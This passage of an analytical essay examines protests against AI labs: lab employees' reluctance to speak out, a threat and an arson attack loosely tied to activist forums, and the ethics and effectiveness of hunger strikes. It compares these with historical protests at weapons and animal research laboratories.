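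Shares give employees another reason not to criticise their company in public. Anthropic's flotation valued it at roughly $1.7 trillion, and its longer-serving staff earn much of their pay in stock. Employees usually receive such shares gradually and lose any that haven't vested if they leave. Suppose an engineer has $2 million in unvested shares and thinks public criticism has a 5% chance of getting them fired. The expected cost is $100,000, and the criticism will probably change nothing. Shares can also affect what people believe, since it is unpleasant to think that one's savings depend on something that might kill everyone.

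Contracts have also discouraged people from speaking, at least those who were leaving. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and threatened in its paperwork to take away shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them. Employees at any lab still have to keep technical secrets. They can say that superintelligence is dangerous without revealing any, but a cautious employee may not want to work out what is safe to say while talking to a protester they don't know.

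DeepMind staff also have the recent example of about 50 people whom Google dismissed in the spring of 2024 after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Those employees had occupied offices, which is very different from talking to protesters on the pavement, but a nervous colleague might not rely on the difference. California's frontier AI law protects some employees who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities or their managers, but it doesn't obviously protect those who tell a hunger striker they agree with him.

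Lab employees do speak up when many of them can do it at once, so agreement cannot explain all of their silence. In early 2026, nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI signed a public letter about military uses of AI, and some employees of both companies then supported Anthropic in its court case against the Pentagon (Fortune, 2026). They did so by signing a court filing in a personal capacity. Even more lab employees signed the letter about pacing AI that July. Acting together is safer because a company that can easily fire one critic would cripple itself by firing several hundred.

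A signatory could also support the letters' requests without leaving the job. Protesters outside the offices, however, have told staff to quit, so an employee who stops to agree with them then has to explain why he is going back to work. A researcher who privately favours a pause might find it easier to sign a letter than to acknowledge the protesters.

### The threat in November 2025

In November 2025, callers told the police that Sam Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices in San Francisco and "murder people". OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. It also told staff to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with the company's logo.

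Goldman reports that Kirchner, then 27, had allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of Stop AI's leaders, during an internal dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning non-violence. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed him and has always been non-violent.

Stop AI was tiny and Kirchner was one of its two central organisers, so the group could not treat this as the act of one troubled member as easily as a large organisation might have. Techdirt cites an earlier count by The Register of four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers. OpenAI had good reason to take a threat from him seriously, and it is understandable that some employees might afterwards have been a little warier of anyone with a Stop AI sign.

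### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone tried to firebomb Altman's house in San Francisco. The suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down.

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said that he had never been a member, but he had used both groups' public online forums. PauseAI said that he had joined its Discord chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Holly Elmore told Goldman that the server was separate from the channels her American organisation uses, and that he had never had an official role. According to Stop AI, he introduced himself on its forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get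 him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting, several months before the attack.

These accounts come from the groups, which have an interest in distancing themselves from him. If they are accurate, he was connected to the movement's online discussions, but nothing suggests that either group knew of the attack or encouraged it. The message about midnight looks ominous now, but in December it would have been hard to distinguish from the many posts in which activists urge each other to come to a protest.

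Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI panic, thinks the groups and writers such as Yudkowsky share some responsibility. She argues that young, anxious people who keep hearing that extinction is imminent may turn to extreme action even if nobody tells them to, and that Kirchner's case was a warning. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that people too easily confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. He also thought that ignoring people's concerns could feed resentment, as it did with the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to them.

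Weiss-Blatt's mechanism is plausible, and it gives activists a good reason to watch their forums and state their rules on violence often. It doesn't by itself show that activists should stop describing the danger as they see it. If the danger is real, people need to hear about it, and the chief executives of all three labs have also signed a warning about extinction. Both explanations could be true, since frightening people and ignoring them might each make violence more likely.

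### Did peaceful protesters pay for it?

The police seem to have treated protesters much the same before and after these events. In February 2025, nine months before the threat, about 35 people gathered at OpenAI and some locked the doors. Officers warned them and then arrested them one by one, according to Golden Gate Xpress' *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji*. KTVU reported three arrests. KTVU also reported that officers arrested and cited the people who blocked Anthropic's entrance in November 2026. The building's owner had asked for those arrests, so they don't show what Anthropic's managers wanted.

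Protesters who stayed off private property could mostly keep protesting. Four months after the lockdown, protesters covered the pavement outside OpenAI in chalk. In July 2026, three months after the attack on Altman's home, hundreds of people marched to all three labs.

Individual blockaders have faced tougher treatment, but this seems to be because of what they did. In early December 2025, Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Kirchner's alleged threat weeks earlier may have made OpenAI or the police less patient, but the order came from one of Reichstadter's earlier arrests. Kaufmyn's trial came two months after the attack on Altman's home, and there is no sign that the attack affected the verdict.

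It is harder to know whether employees became less willing to talk. Telling staff to hide their badges implies that a stranger outside might be dangerous, and it would be natural for them to walk faster past a crowd. But while some OpenAI employees avoided eye contact in March 2026, many DeepMind employees had done the same in September 2025, before the threat, and people also avoid eye contact with protesters they don't fear.

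The attack's clearest effect on peaceful activists was to distract and worry them. Elmore was flying to Washington to prepare a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when it happened, and when she landed she faced questions about a man she had never worked with. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said some members were anxious about being associated with the attack. She thought their protests mattered more than ever, because they gave people "something other than violence to do".

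## Is a hunger strike a defensible way to press a lab?

Safety insiders argued about this in September 2025, mostly on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and X. The question came up again when Callender stopped eating outside Anthropic in November 2026. Critics thought that fasting would fail or hurt someone, but few of them wanted people to leave the labs alone. A short fast with a public stopping point and a doctor involved is fairly easy to defend, but a fast to the death is not, even if the striker is right about the danger.

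### Samin against Trazzi

Mikhail Samin praised the strikers' courage but said he wished they hadn't started. He thought a hunger strike could be powerful if it had a just demand, a wise strategy, a group of supporters, and a target who would either give in or look like a villain for refusing. In his view, these strikes didn't meet that standard. He called them "vibe-protesting", meaning that people sense something terrible coming, feel powerless, and look for something to do. He asked would-be strikers to spend more than five minutes working out how a fast would change anything.

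Trazzi replied from outside DeepMind, taking the criticisms one at a time.

| Samin's criticism | Trazzi's reply |
|---|---|
| A few outsiders can't make a company accept such demands | His request was reasonable given Hassabis's own statements, so DeepMind might accept it |
| The tactic needs a villain | He had never portrayed Hassabis as one |
| American media rarely give hunger strikes much coverage | Business Insider had already run two pieces, and he had given three interviews in a day |
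| The strikers feel powerless and are acting on vibes | He found it empowering, had thought about it a lot, and wanted to support Reichstadter |
| Nobody should risk their life for this | He was watching his health and thought fasts of this length were relatively safe |

He also said that most of the criticism applied to Reichstadter, not him, and Samin agreed. Samin had talked to Reichstadter before the fast and thought he was doing it mainly because it felt right. That fits what Reichstadter said in the *Day 16 hunger strike* interview, that he couldn't live with himself unless he did everything in his power to ensure "a world for my children". People often protest out of conscience without calculating the results, and we don't usually think less of them for it. But Reichstadter also wanted Amodei to do something, so it was fair to ask whether fasting made that more likely.

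Trazzi defended Reichstadter by saying that the London strike would not have happened without him. That defence works only if the London strike did some good, which was the point in dispute.

Samin's argument about the press was stronger. He said he would change his mind somewhat if a piece with a good message went viral in the United States. When Trazzi released his documentary the following January, he listed The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News among the outlets that had covered the strike. Of these three, only The Verge is American, so Samin could reasonably say that his test had not been met.

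Others were less sure than either of them. Reuben Adams, another LessWrong user, guessed that the two strikes had done more good than harm, partly because they showed people who already shared the strikers' fears that they could protest in public. But he found the comments on X and Reddit "mostly pretty dire", and worried that the strikes had made the issue look like one for "loonies". In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, a reader who had reviewed the research on large non-violent protests was about 90% confident that they are effective, but very uncertain about hunger strikes, which are a different sort of protest. The reader objected mainly to how quickly people had dismissed hunger strikes.

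In December 2026, on the tenth day of Callender's hunger strike, Pho described a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. An outsider might conclude that they don't believe the danger is that urgent. Samin is a counterexample. He wrote that he would give up his life for some small chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, but he didn't think starving outside an office offered that chance.

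### Three kinds of fast

In a fast to the death, the striker says he will go on until he wins or dies. In a fast with a medical limit, he says beforehand that he will stop if his health declines to a set point. A symbolic fast is short enough to be safe for most healthy adults and ends on a fixed date, whatever the target does.

The World Medical Association, which represents national doctors' organisations, makes a similar distinction in its Declaration of Malta, the main international guidance for doctors treating hunger strikers. The declaration, adopted in 1991 and last revised in 2017, says that short refusals of food rarely raise ethical problems, but long ones can kill or permanently injure people. It also says that hunger strikers usually don't want to die, though some are prepared to.

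Nobody is known to have announced a fast to the death outside a lab. Reichstadter's open-ended strike came closest. Callender set health limits for his fast, and Sheremet capped his at three weeks. Sky Parker's planned four-day fast and the Thanksgiving table with empty plates were symbolic.

Samuel Shadrach, a LessWrong user who fasted in 2025 to demand a treaty between the United States and China, is harder to classify. He wrote in *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI* that he would fast for at least 18 days but not to death, and he gave no end date. He didn't fast at a lab because he lacked a visa and money, and said that $20,000 would solve the problem.

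### Is it blackmail?

One objection treats a hunger strike as a kind of blackmail:

1. The striker threatens to harm himself unless the lab does what he wants.
2. If the lab gives in, other people will learn that such threats work.
3. Some of them will then make the same threat for worse causes.
4. So the lab should refuse, even if it would otherwise have agreed.

A LessWrong user who had talked to Trazzi before his strike told him that DeepMind should ignore him if he wasn't willing to die, and should still ignore him if he was willing and did die, though the world would then lose someone useful. The user did not expect Trazzi to starve himself to the point of serious harm and concluded that the threat was empty.

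But critics can't easily call the same strike both an empty threat and blackmail, since an empty threat is hardly blackmail. The argument's last step is also too strong. A lab can avoid rewarding threats by giving a striker the answer it would have given to the same request in a letter. If it refuses a request it thinks is right because a striker made it, the strike has still changed its decision, and for the worse. In practice the public would probably see any agreement as surrender, so a lab might prefer to wait until the fast was over before agreeing.

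Whether a real threat of this kind is wrong depends on what pressure it creates. Gandhi, who fasted many times, wrote in 1924 that people should fast only against those who love them, to reform them and not to extort rights. His 1932 fast in prison was harder to defend. He was protesting a plan to give the castes then called untouchable separate electorates. Their leader, B. R. Ambedkar, had fought for the plan but gave most of it up, partly because he feared reprisals against his people if Gandhi died. He later called the fast "a foul and filthy act".

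People can coerce others by harming only themselves if third parties are likely to take revenge. The labs can't entirely dismiss the threat of revenge after the attack on Altman's home in April 2026. A peaceful striker would not be to blame if a stranger attacked Anthropic's staff after his death, but he should consider that possibility before he risks dying at the company's office.

The pressure is usually much milder. According to Tom's Hardware, Callender said that a fast of more than 40 days would make Anthropic look bad, so he clearly meant to pressure the company. InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026) says he wanted to avoid a fast that long to spare Anthropic the bad publicity, which looks like a misreading of the same remark. Either way, no company has a right to good publicity, and protesters with placards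 can threaten it too.

The blackmail objection is therefore a serious one against a fast to the death. It is weaker against a fast with a medical limit, because the lab can wait for the striker to stop, and weaker still if the striker publishes the limit. This gives strikers an awkward incentive to be vague about when they will stop. The objection does not apply to a symbolic fast such as Parker's, which would have ended on the same day whatever Anthropic did.

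### What the suffering proves

Anyone can post online that AI might kill everyone, but a person who goes without food for weeks to say so probably means it, because fasting that long is unpleasant and somewhat dangerous. Defenders argue that this gives onlookers a reason to take the fear seriously and look at the arguments behind it. One commenter asked Shadrach how a fast that would stop short of death could move any decision-maker. Another replied that it was "a costly signal" and made people wonder why he was suffering on purpose.

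A hunger strike is good evidence of sincerity. An onlooker might initially think there is a 50% chance that a campaigner truly fears extinction. If one in 1,000 sincere campaigners would fast for a month, but only one in 10,000 insincere ones, then seeing the campaigner do so should make the onlooker about 91% sure that the fear is genuine.

A hunger strike is much weaker as evidence that the fear is correct. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe should stay at 10% if frightened people are equally likely to fast whether or not they are right. Even if frightened people were twice as likely to fast when they were right, that estimate should rise only to about 18%. Samin made this point when he said the public needed to hear that scientists think AI might kill everyone, and why, not just that someone was very scared.

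The signal is also less specific if the striker has made similar sacrifices before. Morgan recounts that two months after his climate fast in 2022, Reichstadter spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. This showed his commitment, but an onlooker might decide that he takes drastic action over many things and that his later fast over AI is weak evidence about AI in particular. Trazzi's fast may have been more informative because he had worked on AI safety and wasn't known for such protests.

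Strikers can also have other motives. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that the Anthropic strike was partly meant to show loyalty to other radicals in the AI safety movement. Shadrach said openly that he wanted attention, and that more subscribers to his channel would help both him and the cause. Both men can still be sincere, since people who want to warn the public need an audience, but their suffering is slightly weaker proof of sincerity because they also gained something from it.

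Greater sacrifice makes a hunger strike more convincing only up to a point. A symbolic fast involves so little hardship that it mostly shows solidarity. A fast of several weeks with a medical limit is hard to explain except by strong belief. But if someone fasts to the death, onlookers may suspect despair or mental illness, and newspapers may write about that instead of AI. A striker who wants to be believed might therefore do better to stop at a point that looks sensible.

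The effect of a hunger strike also depends on what its audience already believes. A commenter who favoured the London strike said Trazzi had reported conversations with two sympathetic DeepMind employees, more than the commenter had expected. But if the two employees already shared Trazzi's fear, as Samin suspected, they could learn from his fast only how strongly he felt it.

### Who might copy it

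The most serious objection is that hunger strikers inspire others to fast, including some who may be ill, very young or suicidal. A movement that celebrates the strikers makes these people more likely to try. The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum said that the Anthropic strike felt closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest, and reported the post about it to the moderators so that fewer people would see it.

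The first step, that one strike inspires others, is hard to dispute. Reichstadter's strike led to Trazzi's, and Trazzi's led to Sheremet's. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen talked about starting her own, and Parker later joined Callender. More extreme protests can spread far more widely. The sociologist Michael Biggs counted more than 500 people who burned themselves in protest in the four decades after the monk Thich Quang Duc did so in Saigon in 1963. Burning is far deadlier than fasting, so this doesn't predict what will happen outside the labs, but it shows that people copy even deadly protests.

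When Dazed asked Trazzi whether more people might put their bodies or freedom on the line, he answered, "That's the goal." He thought things might become more drastic as people grew desperate, and then mentioned people aged 16 or 18. He may only have meant that the young have the most to lose. Still, a striker who hopes others will imitate him has some responsibility for who they are, and they should not include a frightened 16-year-old.

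A LessWrong user pointed out a further problem with fasting to recruit others. Recruits who aren't willing to die make a threat as empty as the first striker's, while any who are willing have been drawn into more danger than he accepted himself. This is a good argument against recruiting people to an open-ended fast but a poor one against recruiting them to a protest meant for publicity, since ten people who each fast for a week could attract more reporters than one person, without anybody threatening to die.

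The harm so far seems small. All the known strikers were adults, and the worst reported effect is that Trazzi fainted. But half a dozen cases are too few to be reassuring, and newspapers might never report on someone who copied the strikers alone at home.

The Declaration of Malta suggests how to reduce the risk. It tells doctors to check that a hunger striker is mentally competent, explain the medical consequences, and talk to him in private in case somebody is pressing him to continue. A doctor can do this without agreeing with the cause. Activists could ask anyone who wants to fast to see a doctor first, and refuse to publicise the fast of anyone who doesn't or who is under 18. Shadrach said he had researched the health risks and planned for emergencies, and that his mental health was manageable, but he asked readers to trust him on the details. He was entitled to his privacy, but a movement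 can't protect vulnerable people if every striker assesses himself.

A hunger strike is most dangerous to imitators when it is a fast to the death and least dangerous when it is symbolic, although skipping food for even a day can be unsafe for someone with diabetes or an eating disorder. A medical limit protects imitators only if they adopt it too, which is another reason for strikers to publish it.

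### If the striker is right, and if he is wrong

Several defenders justify hunger strikes by how much is at stake. One LessWrong user replied to Samin that they were "willing to die to prevent human extinction" and that "the math is trivial."

A hunger strike seems to need only a tiny effect on extinction risk to justify the danger to the striker. Suppose a long fast carries a 1% risk of death. With about eight billion people alive, it would save more lives than it took, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 800 billion. An error in the striker's estimate of the extinction risk hardly changes this. The fast would have to remove one part in 400 billion of that risk if it is really 50%, and one part in four billion if it is only 0.5%. Nobody can estimate effects this small.

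The fast might increase the risk from AI. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it slightly lowers the risk and a 60% chance that it raises it by the same amount, for example by making people associate the issue with cranks. The fast then does harm on average, and the greater the danger from AI, the greater the harm. A striker can therefore be right about extinction and still be wrong to fast. Samin accepts that the danger is grave but thinks the strikers are wrong that fasting reduces it, so showing that the danger is grave doesn't answer him.

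The calculation would also justify too much. If a one-in-800-billion improvement justifies risking one's own life, a slightly larger one would justify risking a bystander's. Most people would reject that, and so did the LessWrong user who found the maths trivial. The user thought the moral rule against risking lives on one's own judgment mostly doesn't apply when the life is one's own, and compared this to how medical ethics treats researchers who experiment on themselves. This is the best defence of the strikers, because it explains why someone who believes the stakes are enormous could justify fasting but not firebombing a house.

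Another user replied that enough people had martyred themselves uselessly to justify a rule against it. The user feared that suicidal people who needed help would use the calculation to talk themselves into dying. Such a rule doesn't require anyone to show that a particular striker is mistaken, because it is meant for people who are likely to be mistaken and can't tell.

There is a statistical reason to expect mistakes. If ten activists consider fasting when it would do harm, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The person who acts tends to be the one with the most optimistic estimate, so a striker whose friends all advise against fasting should probably give their view more weight than his own. Samin made much the same point when he urged people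 to assume that someone ready to sacrifice their life has got the maths wrong, especially if a community with the same values disagrees.

Shadrach wrote that he might consider a more extreme protest, fasting to death, if there was a more than 50% chance that superintelligence was less than a year away. That condition depends on how close the danger is but leaves out whether his death would reduce it, which is an easy mistake to make. If superintelligence were that close, his death would have very little time to change anything.

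It also matters whether a mistake can be undone. If AI turns out to be safe, a striker who stopped after three weeks will have suffered for nothing but will usually recover, while one who died will never learn that he was wrong. This is a particular worry for anyone who shares Kaufmyn's fear of extinction within a few years, since they may learn quite soon whether the danger was as near as it seemed. Reichstadter, whom Wilkins described in *Defiance AI-o* as seeing AGI as a threat "to be resisted at any cost", fortunately stopped before the strike killed him.

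Finally, a mistaken striker could harm other people if he got his way. If Anthropic had closed because of Reichstadter's fast and the danger had been imaginary, patients and customers might have lost useful technology, whereas almost nothing would have been lost if Hassabis had made the conditional promise Trazzi wanted. So the larger the demand, the surer a striker should be of his estimate of the danger. A symbolic fast passes this test easily because it risks little and compels nobody. A limited one passes if the demand is modest and there is some reason to think the fast will help. It is hard to see how any evidence now available could justify a fast to the death.

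### Prisoners and free citizens

Most discussion of hunger strikes concerns prisoners, and the usual defence of the tactic fits them best. The Declaration of Malta describes hunger strikes as often a protest by "people who lack other ways of making their demands known". The title of political theorist Guy Aitchison's 2022 article on the ethics of hunger strikes, *Fragility as Strength*, suits a prisoner, who can't leave, organise a march or speak freely to reporters, and whose body may be the only thing he still controls.

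The authorities are also responsible for keeping a prisoner on hunger strike alive, so they can't claim that it has nothing to do with them if he starves. He is often protesting about his own trial or treatment, which they can change.

Little of this was true of the strikers outside the Anthropic and DeepMind offices. Trazzi could make films, give interviews and organise marches, and has done all three. The strikers could go home whenever they liked. Neither company had locked them up or had any duty to feed them, so neither would have been responsible for a death in the way a prison is.

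Reichstadter could object that Anthropic is endangering him without his consent, and that he has had no vote on it. Sheremet, who came from Amsterdam, couldn't vote for the government of either country where the strikes took place. If the risk is as large as they think, ordinary democratic channels have not given them much protection.

Strikers who can't stop something they consider terrible have a serious complaint, but they aren't in a prisoner's position. Nearly every citizen lacks that power, and most still have other means to try. The complaint might justify breaking a minor law or sitting outside an office for a month. To justify risking death, a striker would also need to explain why lawful protest, lobbying and the courts had no reasonable chance of working in the time left, and Reichstadter began his strike when Stop AI was only about a year old.

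Free strikers have a stronger case than prisoners in one respect, because their consent is easier to trust. A prisoner may fast because his cellmates expect him to, and the state may force-feed him, which the World Medical Association condemns as inhuman and degrading even when the aim is to help. A free person can choose a doctor, leave the protest site to think, and stop without asking anyone. This supports his right to fast, which hardly any of the critics disputed, but it doesn't show that he needs to fast.

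In Trazzi's case, there turned out to be another way to get an answer. In an interview four months later, a journalist asked Hassabis about a pause, and he came close to making the promise. The strike may have made that question more likely.

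## What did protests at weapons and animal research laboratories achieve?

Activists had already used most of the AI protesters' tactics, including blockades and long fasts, against weapons and animal research laboratories. A few of those campaigns made a university give up a laboratory or drop plans for a new one. The research nearly always continued, often elsewhere or under another owner. The campaigns that did the most damage to their targets also involved arson and threats, so we can learn little from them about what a lawful picket can do.

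| Target | What protesters wanted | What the institution did | What happened to the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, 1969 | An end to war research | Gave up the laboratory | Continued under an independent owner |
| Stanford and its research institute, 1967–70 | An end to war research at both | Barred classified work from campus and sold the institute | Continued at the institute, which took some of the campus work too |
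| Lawrence Livermore, 1982–83 | An end to nuclear weapons work | Stayed open | Continued |
| University of California, 2007 | A debate on leaving the weapons laboratories | Refused to hold one | Continued |
| Cambridge's primate centre, until 2004 | No centre | Dropped the plan | Funders looked for other places to do it |
| Oxford's animal laboratory, 2004–08 | No laboratory | Finished it late | Went ahead |
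| Huntingdon Life Sciences, from 1999 | Closure | Lost suppliers but survived | Continued |

### MIT's missile laboratory

In the 1960s, MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory designed guidance systems for the nuclear missiles on American submarines and for the Apollo missions to the Moon. Opponents of the Vietnam War wanted the university to stop all its war research.

MIT began to make concessions before the biggest protest took place. In the spring of 1969, a study group appointed by the university recommended keeping the laboratory but shifting its work towards domestic and social problems. In October, MIT's president, Howard Johnson, told the faculty that the university would not renew the laboratory's contract for Polaris and Poseidon missile guidance (The Harvard Crimson, 1969). Charles Stark Draper, who had founded the laboratory and still ran it, retired over the new policy. According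 to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969), Draper did not object to research on cities but warned that there was too little money for it and that some of his staff would leave.

The November Action Coalition, a radical group, thought the university was bluffing. It obtained a memo by Draper's successor, Charles Miller, which it said proved that the conversion plan was "nothing but a fraud". In *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC* (Sternhell, 1969), Miller said that time would show how wrong the coalition was. The following week, 375 demonstrators tried to block the laboratory's five entrances. *Police Rout NAC Pickets In Protest at M. I. T. Lab* (Sternhell, 1969) reports that several hundred police in riot gear drove them off and made one arrest.

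In May 1970, Johnson announced that MIT would give up the laboratory. The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs* quotes him as saying that the decision rested heavily on the earlier ban on military work. Draper had probably been right about the money, since a laboratory that depended on defence contracts was unlikely to last at a university that refused them. MIT kept its Lincoln Laboratory, which also did military research, because that work was "not so close to the hardware".

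MIT announced the policy in October, so the November blockade can't explain it. Months of earlier argument, including a one-day research stoppage by scientists in March, probably had more influence. But the protesters wanted the research to end, and it didn't. The laboratory became independent in 1973 and took Draper's name. Wiltshire later found in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* that nuclear guidance was still its main business, many local academics still had ties to it, and protesters were picketing it every week.

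### What Stanford gave up

Stanford provides better evidence that protest can change a university's decisions, because its faculty considered secret military research both before and after the protests grew. In May 1966, about 50 people picketed the administration over classified contracts. A faculty subcommittee studied the subject for the next year and largely endorsed the existing rules. *The Cold War and American Science* (Leslie, 1993) describes a very different decision after the protests grew.

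By then the students' main target was the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a nonprofit that the university had set up in 1946 to do contract research for industry. In 1965 about 64% of its revenue came from the military. From that year on, activists leaked details of its work on chemical weapons and counterinsurgency to underground newspapers, apparently with help from people inside. In April 1969 the activists demanded an end to that work and to all classified research at SRI and on campus.

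On 9 April they occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory on campus. University press releases in A3M Reunion's *Historical Archive* show that they had first voted to reject the trustees' response to their demands as "unacceptable". They held the building for nine days, set up a child care centre in it and used its print shop to publish exposés. They left when the president threatened to suspend them. That day some 8,000 people attended an outdoor meeting and voted overwhelmingly to commend the protesters. About half pledged to reoccupy the laboratory or find another way to force the administration to act if the trustees did not respond acceptably by mid-May.

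Six days later, on 24 April, the academic senate passed rules that effectively banned classified research from campus. The senate probably would not have done this so soon without the occupation, although the dean of engineering had already promised to phase out classified contracts, hoping to prevent stricter limits.

Some of the research moved elsewhere. Twenty-five people left a campus laboratory for SRI and took $800,000 in contracts with them, while six others went into business for themselves. Stanford's electronics laboratories had about $2 million in classified contracts that broke the new rules. It is unclear what happened to the rest.

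In May, the trustees voted to divest SRI with no restrictions on its research. They later agreed to let it buy itself for 1% of its gross revenue, up to a total of $25 million. Reaching that total would have taken about 43 years if SRI had paid 1% every year and its revenue had stayed at the 1969 level.

The students considered the decision a defeat. They blocked the entrance to an SRI building, and police used clubs and tear gas to drive them back to campus. On the committee that had studied SRI's future, a radical minority had opposed selling it because they wanted Stanford to take control and change its work. SRI's staff had shown little sympathy for limits on their contracts and considerable support for leaving the university, so the trustees' decision gave them much of what they wanted. Stanford ended its ties to SRI's military research, but it also gave up any say over the institute,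 which had $28.7 million in military contracts.

As a university, Stanford was vulnerable to this kind of pressure because weapons research was a sideline that embarrassed many of its members. It could satisfy them by getting rid of the laboratory, which addressed objections to Stanford's involvement but not to the weapons themselves.

### Mass arrests at Livermore

The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, east of San Francisco, designs nuclear weapons for the US government. The Livermore Action Group blocked its gates repeatedly in 1982. The blockade on 21 June was the fifth since February and by far the largest, according to *Blockading the Bombmakers* (Stallone, 1982), a report in an activist newspaper. Protesters sat down in waves, so each time the police cleared one line, another formed further down the road. Police had arrested 1,332 of about 4,000 people by 1:30 pm, and they arrested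 another 89 the next day. The county reduced the charges to jaywalking to avoid paying for jury trials, and everyone was free within three days.

Jack Kahn, a senior official at the laboratory, put the cost of security that Monday at between $500,000 and $1 million. Stallone pointed out that this was roughly what the laboratory spent each working day on developing nuclear weapons. A blockade on that scale exhausted the protesters and was expensive for the police, but the security cost was trivial compared with the laboratory's annual budget.

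On 20 June 1983 the group tried again. Police arrested 980 adults and 72 juveniles, and this time the district attorney asked for two years' probation, which would have discouraged people from coming back. Most of the adults refused to attend their hearings and stayed in the tents where the county was holding them. The tents alone cost $20,000 a day to rent. After more than a week, the district attorney dropped probation, and the judges settled for eight more days in jail or a $240 fine (Stallone 1983).

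The prisoners' numbers gave them power over the county, which was paying for the tents, but not over the laboratory, which the federal government funded.

The blockades don't seem to have changed many employees' minds either. Kahn told The Christian Science Monitor (*Why arms protesters in US turn to civil disobedience*) that employees and protesters had similar goals, but that peace required talks from "a point of strength". Employees of AI labs who think a careful company must stay ahead use much the same reasoning.

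By autumn 1983, many in the Livermore Action Group thought that relying on mass arrests had shut out people who weren't prepared to go to jail. Haber (1983), in *Livermore Action Group Adopts New Strategy, Fall 1983*, describes the group's attempt to broaden its support. The laboratory still exists, and protests there have continued. In August 2019, police arrested 42 people at its west gate, out of a crowd of just over 100, according to Livermore Patch's *42 Demonstrators Arrested During Livermore Lab Protest* (2019).

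Some participants claim a less direct success. *Livermore, thirty years on* (Waging Nonviolence, 2012), written by a man who was jailed for an earlier blockade in 1982, accepts that the laboratory fended off its opponents. But it argues that the worldwide movement against nuclear weapons, of which the blockades were a modest part, created the conditions for later arms control agreements, including the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. This is plausible for the movement as a whole, which was enormous. Its effect is hard to separate from the effects of Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power and the end of the Cold War, and the effect of one blockade in California is even harder to isolate. The test ban treaty has also never come into force, and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

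### Three fasts

On 6 August 1983, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, a small international group began an open-ended fast called the Fast for Life, with centres in Oakland, Paris and Bonn. The fasters knew they might die, but said they would not eat until arms talks in Geneva showed that a halt to the spread of nuclear weapons was coming.

Most of the fasters stopped after 40 days, as their doctors grew more worried. One of the Californians, Dorothy Granada, had lost 40 pounds and part of her sight. Karen Harrison, in Canada, fasted for about 60 days. Sympathetic politicians gave the fasters a good deal of attention. Pierre Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, met Harrison, and President Mitterrand of France later met the French fasters for two hours. But Ronald Reagan and Yuri Andropov, whose countries had most of the weapons, gave no public support. New American missiles began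 to arrive in western Europe that November.

The students who fasted at the University of California in May 2007 asked for much less. The university managed both Livermore and Los Alamos, the other main American nuclear weapons laboratory. More than 40 people on four campuses took part, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *University of California students campaign against nuclear weapons, 2007*. They wanted the university's governing regents to debate a resolution to cut its ties with the laboratories. But Daily Nexus' *Students Go on Hunger Strike to Protest Weapons* (2007) reports that the 15 strikers at Santa Barbara demanded that the university withdraw from the laboratories, and called their strike indefinite.

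Before they began, some of the Berkeley strikers checked their plan against Gandhi's rules for fasting, which Collonge lists in *Awakening the Conscience of Nuclear Scientists*. The faster should have self-control and the community's respect, should already have tried other non-violent methods, and should make a demand the other side can meet. The fast should be aimed at people who care about the faster. The students had a good case on each point. Their coalition had campaigned for five years, the debate they demanded would have taken the regents an hour, and a university has some duty to look after its students.

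The fast still failed, ending after nine days when the regents met on 17 May and declined to hold the debate. Students then sat down in the meeting, and police arrested 13 of them. Immediately afterwards, several regents offered for the first time to talk to the strike's leaders, so the sit-in may have mattered more than the fast. The regents never debated the contracts, and the coalition broke up in 2010.

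The timing was also poor. The day before the strike began, the university and its private partners won a competition to keep managing Livermore, the Santa Barbara Independent reported. If the regents had withdrawn, the government could have found another manager, much as the missile work at MIT passed to another owner. Collonge knew that the students had not achieved separation, but she valued the fast for bringing many new people into the campaign and for the sympathetic coverage it received in the national press.

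Barry Horne was serving 18 years in an English prison for firebombing when he stopped eating on 6 October 1998. He wanted the Labour government to set up a royal commission on animal experiments, and said it had broken a promise to do so. The government refused to negotiate under threat. A group calling itself the Animal Rights Militia threatened to assassinate ten people if he died. Horne ended the fast after 68 days without getting the commission. He died of liver failure in November 2001, during a later hunger strike.

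A government could easily have met Horne's demand, and he risked more than any of the AI strikers has. But the threats made it even harder for ministers to agree, because doing so would have seemed to reward people who talked of murder.

### Cambridge and Oxford

In 1998 Cambridge University proposed a centre for brain research on monkeys, which would have been the largest primate laboratory in Europe. Animal rights groups wanted the university to abandon the plan, and their demonstrations in the city sometimes caused huge traffic jams.

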